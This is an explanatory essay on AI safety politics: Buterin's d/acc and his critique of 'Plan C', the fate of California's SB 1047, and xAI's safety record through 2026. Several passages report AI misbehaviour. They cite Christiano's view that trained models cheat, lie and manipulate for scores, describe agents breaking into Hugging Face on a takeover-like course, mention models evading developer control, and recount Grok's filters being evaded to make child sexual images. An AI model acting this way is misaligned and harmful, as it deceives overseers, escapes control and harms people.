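Buterin addressed this question in July 2025 in a reply to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objected that AI 2027 lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. AI 2027 also predicts that AI will produce spectacular advances in medicine, so he thought people should by then have much better ways to detect and block a disease. He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion, where people could use their own AI systems to protect themselves. He concluded that if defence is possible, there is less reason to let one supposedly good country or company get far ahead.

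This is a good criticism of the scenario, but people also have to install the defences. In the interview a year earlier, Buterin had complained that efforts to clean indoor air had stalled after Covid, even though everyone who had thought about it agreed it was important. He estimated that many such measures would need at most $5 billion of government money and no coercion. If governments neglected them just after a pandemic that killed millions, they may not hurry to install defences against a danger nobody has seen yet.

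His argument also assumes that progress is gradual enough for defenders to keep up. He told 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden leap, such as nanotechnology or a way to multiply computing power by 100. Whoever made the leap could use it to find other improvements before anyone else, and then take over. A defence that takes five years to install would not be ready in time if the leap took a month.

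Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks something of this kind could happen soon. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures he gave in November. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that think much faster than people and do almost everything better. He thinks they would have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, which are nearly all the areas Buterin wants to defend. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. This is one expert's judgement of a probability nobody can measure, but if he is even roughly right, defensive technologies such as better air filters won't be enough.

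Many of Buterin's defences, such as the personal model that checks a payment for fraud, also depend on AI. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. A defensive model trained this way could be as untrustworthy as the attacker. Simple defences that don't use AI, such as air filters, are safer in this respect.

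Ramez Naam, a technologist who favours spreading AI widely, proposes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) using AIs from different developers to check one another. This would help if the models had different faults, but models trained in similar ways may well have the same ones. Naam says he would reconsider his position if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". Buterin already takes that risk seriously enough to want a way of slowing AI development held in reserve.

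Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, rather than wait to use a brake, until governments and companies have what they need to stop later. He also thinks "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He believes the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. If that counts as a warning sign, Buterin's condition for using a brake may be very close to being met before anyone has built one.

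### Tools that work for both sides

Defensive technology can also help attackers. Buterin's own example in the interview was Ukraine, which has no real navy but cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The kind of weapons it used could protect every island in the world, or sink merchant ships. He warned that someone who starts building weapons because of Ukraine may find a year later that the war in the news is in Gaza. Software that finds security flaws has the same problem, because it helps whoever runs it first.

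The objection is much weaker for clean air, masks and vaccines, which are hard to use against anyone. So "defensive" describes some of Buterin's projects far better than others. Defences can also go out of date. 80,000 Hours compares d/acc to the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls. These reduced the toll of invasions until attackers developed better siege weapons.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Buterin sympathises with the companies that release them, including those in China. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that closed models could leave countries dependent on a few firms. Naam says broad access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites.

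In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz answers that the most capable open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He argues that no law can let everyone publish any open model they like and also prevent a catastrophe. He is right that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, or stop them from training it to ignore its safety rules. Defenders get the same model, but they have to repair every important system, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. Keeping a model closed protects people from strangers who would misuse it, but not from its developer's own mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

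Buterin has suggested a compromise, which he calls a "transparent sandbox", for people who worry more about open models than he does. Several countries would each physically hold part of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so no single organisation would have the whole model. But the countries would have to keep cooperating to run it, and they would always have a reason to stop, because a model in one data centre would be faster.

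### The Shiba Inu gift

Buterin's largest contribution to AI safety came from cryptocurrency that strangers had sent him. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all their tokens to promote it. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. CryptoPotato reports that he expected the bubble to burst, so he quickly exchanged some for ether and gave the proceeds to various causes. He then gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, which supported medical relief in India, and half to FLI.

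Few people were trading the tokens, so Buterin did not think either group could sell many before the price collapsed. But FLI sold its share for around $500 million. The $665 million that others report for the gift is probably its value on paper when FLI received it.

He chose FLI because it planned to work on biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as on peace and better public reasoning. In March 2026 he wrote on X that FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigning, and that his gift did not mean he agreed with its current politics. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that the situation had changed since 2021, because artificial general intelligence was now much closer and large AI companies had huge sums for lobbying.

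Buterin worried that big, well-funded political campaigns would lead to solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile". For example, governments might require AI models and machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests. He thinks that people could easily get around such limits and that governments would then ban open models or give one approved company control of the technology. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

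FLI has a strong argument too. If AI companies lobby and nobody lobbies against them, lawmakers will mostly hear from the companies, and secure hardware won't change that. Buterin's own proposals also depend on politics, since someone has to persuade legislators to pass the liability laws he wants and the major powers have to agree to the standby brake. His objection is a more convincing argument for being careful about which laws to campaign for than for not campaigning at all.

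Buterin could do little except object, because he had given FLI the money all at once. Moskovitz could stop paying some of his grantees when he lost confidence in them in 2024. The $40 million Buterin has put into hardware and related systems since his donation to FLI is only 8% of what FLI received.

### Against "Plan C"

In November 2026 Buterin criticised another group of safety advocates, who hope that a careful company will win the AI race. He was answering Scott Alexander, a popular essayist he has admired since he was a teenager. In July, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had presented a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. In a later post, "Against SURA", Alexander considered what to do if that proposal failed.

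In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others race ahead. Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C. He thinks the fallback gets worse if the most careful people leave the leading companies.

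Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C roughly as follows:

1. The companies that care about safety race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

EconoTimes says the plan includes a push for a worldwide halt, but in Buterin's own summary only the safety-minded companies pause. In his version their rivals keep working, so the safety-minded companies have to complete the third step within whatever lead the first step gave them.

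Buterin objects that several companies could follow this plan at once, each convinced that it was the good one. They would then race one another, and each would see the others' speed as a threat. He says Plan C and an openly nationalistic call for America to dominate AI are in practice "basically the exact same thing". He also cites Alexander's own argument, from an old essay, for preferring weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, to weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A head start in AI is the second kind of weapon because it works for whoever has it.

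This criticism also applies to Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose investments in Anthropic look a lot like early bets on Plan C. Both men have since called for the companies to slow down.

Alexander can fairly reply that a rule about how everyone should behave doesn't tell a careful company what to do when its rivals ignore the rule. If the careful people quit and the race continues, careless people will finish it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026), the head of Resolution, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. This would risk some of the company's lead but wouldn't take it out of the race, so it meets much of Alexander's objection. It also fits Buterin's principle, because the world would be better off if every company did the same.

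Buterin is less definite about what individuals should do. He sees quitting and publicly explaining why as one option, and working only on things that clearly benefit society as another. He claims at most "medium confidence" in any part of his essay.

### A disagreement about power

Speed alone doesn't explain where Buterin stands. The table also sorts the positions by how many people would end up controlling advanced AI.

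| | Build quickly | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| A few control it | Plan C; an American race for dominance | A pause enforced by a powerful world body |
| Many control it | e/acc; Naam's plural AI | Buterin's position since November 2026 |

Buterin began between the two camps on how fast AI should develop, and has moved toward the people who want to slow down. He disagrees with parts of both camps about power. He rejects a race that one company or country wins, even if its leaders are effective altruists, and he fears the institutions that could enforce a worldwide pause. A pause by a single company, like the one Irving describes, would not need such institutions.

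In the interview, Buterin said a worldwide pause would need something close to a global government. A company that stopped just short of a deadly superintelligence could still make trillions of dollars, so whoever enforced the limit would have to be very powerful. The same body might later ban genetic enhancement, and eventually hold back technology in general. He said this worry isn't limited to libertarians, because people might accept world rule by their own government, but few would accept it from a major government picked at random.

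D/acc is mainly a position on who should hold power, combined with a bet that AI will advance slowly enough for ordinary defences to work. The position on power is stronger because it applies whether AI arrives in three years or thirty. If the bet fails, Buterin must rely on his standby brake. He said of a global authority over AI that "lots of people will try to gain control of it", and the same would surely be true of the brake.

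## Why did Elon Musk endorse SB 1047, and did it matter?

Buterin had doubts about SB 1047 because rules like it can quickly become outdated. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in August 2024, two days before the California Assembly voted on it, although his company, xAI, would have had to obey it.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill that February. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, Economic Security's main interest was the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own.

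### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to developers of "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition) and computing power that cost more than $100 million at market rates. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) also had to follow the rules if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

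Suppose a developer can rent a chip for $2 an hour, and the chip performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time.

| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 133 million | $267 million | Yes |
| Medium-sized model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 33 million | $67 million | No |
| Model trained after rents fall to $1 an hour | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 80 million | $80 million | No |

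At $2 an hour, the model in the bottom row would have cost $160 million, and the bill would have covered it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the required number of operations, but the dollar amounts could have risen only with inflation. So as computing got cheaper, the law would have stopped applying to models of a size it once covered.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against sophisticated hackers, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and it could not release the model if the risk of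 such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Developers would write their own protocols, so the bill left most of the technical choices to them.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage if the cause was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI acting, with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. Harm from information a model provided did not count if an ordinary person could find that information elsewhere.

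The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner about concerns over critical harm, or punish them for doing so. This protection applied even when the model that raised the concern was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30% for later violations. For the large model in the table, the maximum fines would be about $27 million for a first violation and $80 million for a later one. Both are small compared with a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could also seek damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could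 consider whether its protocol was worse than its competitors', so a developer that took fewer precautions would have been easier to sue.

### What the August amendments removed

An earlier version of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In mid-August legislators removed it and gave some of its powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, though a nine-member Board of Frontier Models still had to approve the agency's rules. They also removed criminal penalties for perjury, so a developer that lied to the state about its safety work would face only civil penalties. They changed the standard developers had to meet in preventing critical harm from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would no longer have a developer's duties, which exempted most start-ups that build on other companies'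 models.

Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligence before a catastrophe. The final text was a little stricter, since it still allowed fines when a threat was imminent and let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to obey the rules before anyone had been hurt.

The change still weakened the bill where it might have helped most. A company that ignored its own protocol would pay no fine if nothing went wrong, so it had less reason to be careful beforehand. Companies that make ordinary products learn from the lawsuits that follow small accidents, but the harms covered by SB 1047 were too severe to learn from in this way.

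### Who opposed it and who supported it

Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Wiener compared the quarrel to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and complained that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. According to ThePrint, Google also expressed concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI.

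Meta had a particular reason to object, because it lets anyone download its Llama models. Meta's Yann LeCun recommended an argument that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI". The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li made a similar claim about the shutdown requirement, but she was mistaken, because the final text only required developers to shut down copies they controlled. Before releasing a model, however, a developer had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies, and it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The bill could therefore have stopped Meta from publishing a sufficiently dangerous model, which is what the bill's supporters wanted.

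Marc Andreessen and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. Astral Codex Ten calls the campaign "confrontational, and dishonest", though it strongly supported the bill itself. It also points out that Li's op-ed against the bill did not mention that the firm had backed her start-up.

Some powerful Democrats opposed the bill, although a senator from their own party wrote it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill-informed" (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*). In a letter written after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

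The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licences. Some employees of the AI laboratories also supported it, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Hollywood actors' union. In a poll with neutral wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

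Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It thought AI might enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. It especially liked the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public. But it worried that the audit rules were ambiguous, that the attorney general might overuse court orders, and that people could abuse the whistleblower protections. Several newspapers fairly described this as cautious support, although the letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

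These positions don't fit well with Andreessen's theory that AI regulation is a way for large companies to keep out small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all afford to comply, yet they resisted the bill. Anthropic even cited the exemption for smaller companies as an advantage of the bill.

### What Musk wrote

On 26 August 2024, Musk posted on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047. He called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset". He said that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and compared AI to any other product that might endanger the public. In another post, quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024), he added that most of the xAI team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too".

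Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, was more excited about Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 than about any other. Opponents had portrayed the bill as an attempt by meddling Democrats to crush progress. Musk builds rockets and electric cars and often attacks Democrats for meddling, so he was hard to portray as one of them.

There is little sign that Musk changed opponents' minds. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, sent a letter opposing the bill on the day of his post, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. She agreed with the bill's aims but feared "unnecessary bureaucracy".

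The endorsement also did not make Musk and Wiener allies. They had already clashed over a California law that stops schools from forcing staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity without the child's consent. Grimes (2024) quotes Musk calling Wiener "an utter scumbag" in *Elon Musk on California’s Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener*, published the day after the veto. Musk deserves credit for supporting a bill by someone he disliked so much, but his hostility made it difficult to build a coalition with him.

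### Why he did it

Musk said he was being consistent, which fits much of what he had done before. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, well before he had an AI company of his own to protect, and in 2023 he signed its letter asking for a pause. But he founded xAI that same year, so his record shows that he had long wanted rules for AI, not that he was willing to hold back without them.

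His critics could point to his quarrel with OpenAI, which he had by then sued twice, as *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) notes. Supporting a bill that OpenAI opposed was an easy way to embarrass it. The bill's whistleblower rules might also have hurt OpenAI more than other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, had given up his shares to avoid signing an agreement that would have stopped him from speaking about the company.

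But the rest of the bill would have been a poor way to hurt OpenAI. Anthropic listed OpenAI among the companies that already had safety frameworks similar to the protocols the bill required. It didn't list xAI, which was only about a year old. So xAI probably had more new work to do than OpenAI, and if something went wrong, a court could have compared its protocol unfavourably with OpenAI's.

Musk may also have wanted to hold back the companies ahead of xAI, but this motive explains his support for SB 1047 much less well than his support for the 2023 pause letter. The suspicion is reasonable for the letter, because the halt it asked for would have given other companies time to catch up with OpenAI. SB 1047 neither paused training nor limited the size of models, and xAI's next large model would have had to meet the same requirements as OpenAI's.

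The bill would almost certainly have covered xAI before long. The company had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. With 100,000 chips like the one in the example above, a developer would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks, at a cost of $133 million. Musk mentioned that his team was in California, but moving it to another state might not have exempted xAI, because the bill's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is.

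Still, obeying the bill would not have cost Musk much. If the protocol, tests and audits had cost $10 million a year, that would have been about one six-hundredth of the $6 billion xAI raised in May 2024. The threat of a large lawsuit after a catastrophe was a more serious burden, but only if he thought xAI might cause a catastrophe. His endorsement is therefore some evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence than support for a cap on training would have been.

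Astral Codex Ten suggests that Dan Hendrycks persuaded Musk. Hendrycks advised xAI on safety and also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. The guess is plausible because he knew the bill well and had Musk's attention. If it is right, Musk's endorsement was less independent than it looked, because one of the bill's backers had prompted it.

Musk most likely endorsed the bill because he believed what he wrote. He had wanted AI regulation for years, someone he trusted was probably recommending this bill, and it required little of xAI. He may also have liked annoying OpenAI, but he didn't need that motive to support the bill.

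### Did it change any votes?

The Senate had approved an earlier version of the bill by a huge majority three months before Musk's post (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), but it had to vote again because the Assembly had amended it.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes an earlier version | 32–1 |
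| 26 August | Musk endorses the bill | — |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended bill | 49–15 |
| 29 August | Senate approves the amendments | 29–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | — |

Sources report different totals for the Assembly vote. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49–15. KQED gives 41–16 in its article and 41–9 in a photo caption, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. The totals probably grew because Assembly members can add their votes after the result is clear.

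The lower count matters because a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly. If only 41 members had voted for it when the result was announced, one more absence could have delayed or defeated it, so Musk could have made a difference by persuading one member. Republicans were perhaps the most likely to listen to him, since he had endorsed Donald Trump for president that July. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill. But nobody has shown that either did so because of Musk, and the members who added their votes later might have voted earlier if the bill had needed them.

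The Senate votes also show no sign that Musk helped the bill. Opposition grew from one senator to nine between May and August, even though the amendments had made the bill milder and Musk had endorsed it. The simplest explanation is that three months of lobbying by the bill's opponents outweighed any influence he had, though he may have kept more senators from opposing it.

No legislator appears to have publicly credited Musk with changing a vote. The press release on the Assembly vote names Hinton and Bengio as supporters but not Musk. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, does the same for the Senate vote the next day. Wiener may have left Musk out for political reasons, since few San Francisco Democrats wanted to boast of his support in an election year, so the omission doesn't prove that Musk had no influence. Musk's effect on the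 votes is unproven, and it was probably small because he posted only two days before the Assembly vote.

His endorsement did more for the public argument. It gave the bill a supporter who ran a large AI laboratory and had no doubts about technology in general, while most of the industry was calling the bill a threat to innovation. But Alexander doubted that any opponents stopped describing the bill as a plot by the big AI companies.

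### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

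He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving.

Newsom complained both that the bill ignored small models and that it was too strict on large ones. These complaints are consistent if he wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models. The state could then impose strict rules on a small system that diagnoses patients and hardly any on a huge one that suggests recipes.

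Regulating uses works badly for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A model that suggests recipes may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and a terrorist won't obey a California law on how models may be used. Only the developer can be expected to take precautions in advance. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument and adds that almost nobody had opposed the bill for being too easy on small models. Most opponents had demanded that it leave small developers alone.

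Newsom was right, though, that cost is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek's cheap model soon showed this, and the state agency could not have lowered the bill's $100 million threshold. These problems were a better reason to let the agency change the dollar amounts as well than to leave the most expensive models without any such rules.

Newsom also began the case in his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he was clearly thinking about the industry. Alexander suspects that he was mainly repaying rich friends. He names the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and mentions Reid Hoffman, who had earlier said that people should pay attention to AI's risks. This shows that the bill's opponents had better access to Newsom than its supporters did, but not that they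 determined his decision. Musk, who was no friend of Newsom's, had no such access.

The legislature could have overridden the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 29 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 49 in the Assembly were five short, and the legislature let the veto stand.

Some of the bill's supporters then considered joining unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to push for a much broader law. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, urged them not to. He thought safety advocates were natural allies of people who wanted technological progress, and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, kept the whistleblower protection and transparency rules, and Newsom signed it a year later.

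## What did Musk do for AI safety after SB 1047?

Musk kept warning about AI after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his company xAI set a poor example. xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, has published less about safety than its leading American rivals and has often published it late. It has also gone to court to block a state AI law. Musk spent much of the period suing OpenAI.

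| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Musk asks a federal court to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company |
| January–May 2025 | Musk works in the Trump administration |
| February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft safety framework |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its first final framework and first model card |
| December 2025 | xAI revises the framework to comply with SB 53 |
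| April 2026 | xAI sues Colorado over its AI law; the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI opens |
| May 2026 | SpaceX agrees to rent a data centre to Anthropic; Musk loses the first phase of his case |
| June 2026 | xAI removes the numerical limits from its framework |
| July 2026 | Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) give xAI an F |
| September 2026 | Musk endorses Dario Amodei's call to slow down |
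| November–December 2026 | Three states sue over sexual images of children made with Grok |

### xAI's safety framework

The draft framework of February 2025 listed tests of dangerous knowledge but gave the most important numbers, the limits, only as "X%" with examples (xAI, 2025). One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average, and xAI suggested 15% as a possible limit for its models.

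xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish the framework, and missed the deadline. Dataconomy (2025) contrasted the delay with Musk's frequent warnings, and reported that the non-profit SaferAI had called xAI's risk management "very weak".

xAI published the final version of its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. It required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

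Both limits were weak. If a model answers 1 in 20 forbidden questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would have passed.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is mostly right, because a model could pass the test and still try to escape its developer's control given the chance. An updated version on LessWrong added that xAI hadn't said whether Grok met the limit on forbidden questions. The company had not replied to AI Lab Watch. xAI later published the instructions against misuse that it had apparently given Grok in late August.

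xAI kept both limits in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. But it widened its idea of a catastrophe. In August it had concentrated on attacks that might cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In December it adopted the definition in SB 53, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people and covers models that evade their developer's control.

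The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains neither limit. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after looking at test results and experts' attempts to break the safeguards. This process covers more than the two weak tests did, and the framework adds large-scale manipulation to the main dangers. But outsiders can no longer check whether xAI is keeping its promise, as they could with the old limits, because xAI hasn't published the standards it uses to judge the risks.

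### Model cards and a failing grade

AI developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing what it can do and how they tested its safety. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It has since published cards more reliably, releasing its first in August 2025 and others for Grok 4.1 in November and Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

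xAI fell short again when it released Grok 4.5 to the public on 9 July 2026. Forkast complained that the model came with no model card and no safety test results. xAI published a card five days after the release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so unless xAI had posted something that Forkast missed, it may have broken the law. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, it published a card within about a day.

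xAI received its harshest rating in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), produced by seven reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Musk had once funded. xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh of nine companies, while Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, no tests of whether its models could do AI research, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, xAI did not fill in FLI's survey, so it may have missed some credit for work it had not made public.

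The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June, and xAI has since dealt with two of their complaints, at least on paper. Under the June framework, release depends on the risk assessment. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes 29 tasks from the company's own AI development, such as debugging training systems. Safety researchers want such tests to warn of the runaway progress that Christiano fears, but xAI presents a high score as a selling point and doesn't say in the card what score would worry it.

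The card also reports that Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, nearly three times the experts' average in the 2025 draft, though xAI may have scored the test differently. xAI calls the model's biological and chemical knowledge "sub-threshold", but its framework no longer contains a number to check this against. xAI relies on refusals instead, and reports that the model complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests when testers tried to trick it, which is a good result if they tried hard enough.

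### Warnings from staff, and images of children

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the article appeared.

The most serious harm that people attribute to Grok is making sexual images and videos of children, which is unrelated to losing control of AI. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's company over this in November 2026. Virginia claims that users posted more than 20,000 such images on X in December 2025 and January 2026, according to 444's *Két amerikai tagállam beperelte Musk cégét* (2026). The states say the filters were inconsistent and easy to evade. SpaceX replied that it had strengthened them and was helping the police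 find the people responsible.

New Mexico went further on 1 December and sued Musk personally. The state says that he and his companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The Grok 4.5 card reports that the model refused every test request for child abuse material, but Grok 4.5 mainly produces text, so the result is weak evidence about image generators.

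These cases also bear on catastrophic risk, because a company that can't stop its product from undressing children, which anyone could have foreseen, is unlikely to handle dangers that are harder to predict.

### Which later laws did xAI accept?

xAI agreed in July 2025 to sign one chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the one on safety and security. It rejected the rest as harmful to innovation and objected especially to the rules on copyright. This was more than Meta did, since Meta refused the whole code. The June 2026 framework follows the safety chapter closely and takes its four main categories of danger from it. Europe therefore seems to have had some effect on xAI's policies.

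In the United States, xAI complied with SB 53, but it was legally required to, so this isn't evidence that Musk supported the law. In December 2025 the company sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In April 2026 it sued Colorado to block a law that requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

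According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI said the law would force it to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company regards developing a model as an "expressive act", which the First Amendment protects in the same way as speech.

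Somebody can want laws against AI catastrophes and still oppose this one, which concerns discrimination. But if training a model is protected speech, as xAI argues, a developer could use the same argument against a law requiring it to train its models to refuse questions about nerve gas. A court would probably consider preventing mass murder a stronger reason for a law than preventing biased lending, but the state would still have to defend the law under a much stricter test. SB 1047 might have faced the same challenge.

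According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day not to enforce the law for the time being, and that the judge suspended the case. The state's legislators were already preparing to rewrite the law, according to the Miami Herald, so xAI was not solely responsible for stopping it.

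Musk's time in the Trump administration probably does not explain the department's help. He ran a cost-cutting programme there until May 2025 but left almost a year before that help, and the administration opposed state AI laws in general. Trump also revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, before Musk had any post.

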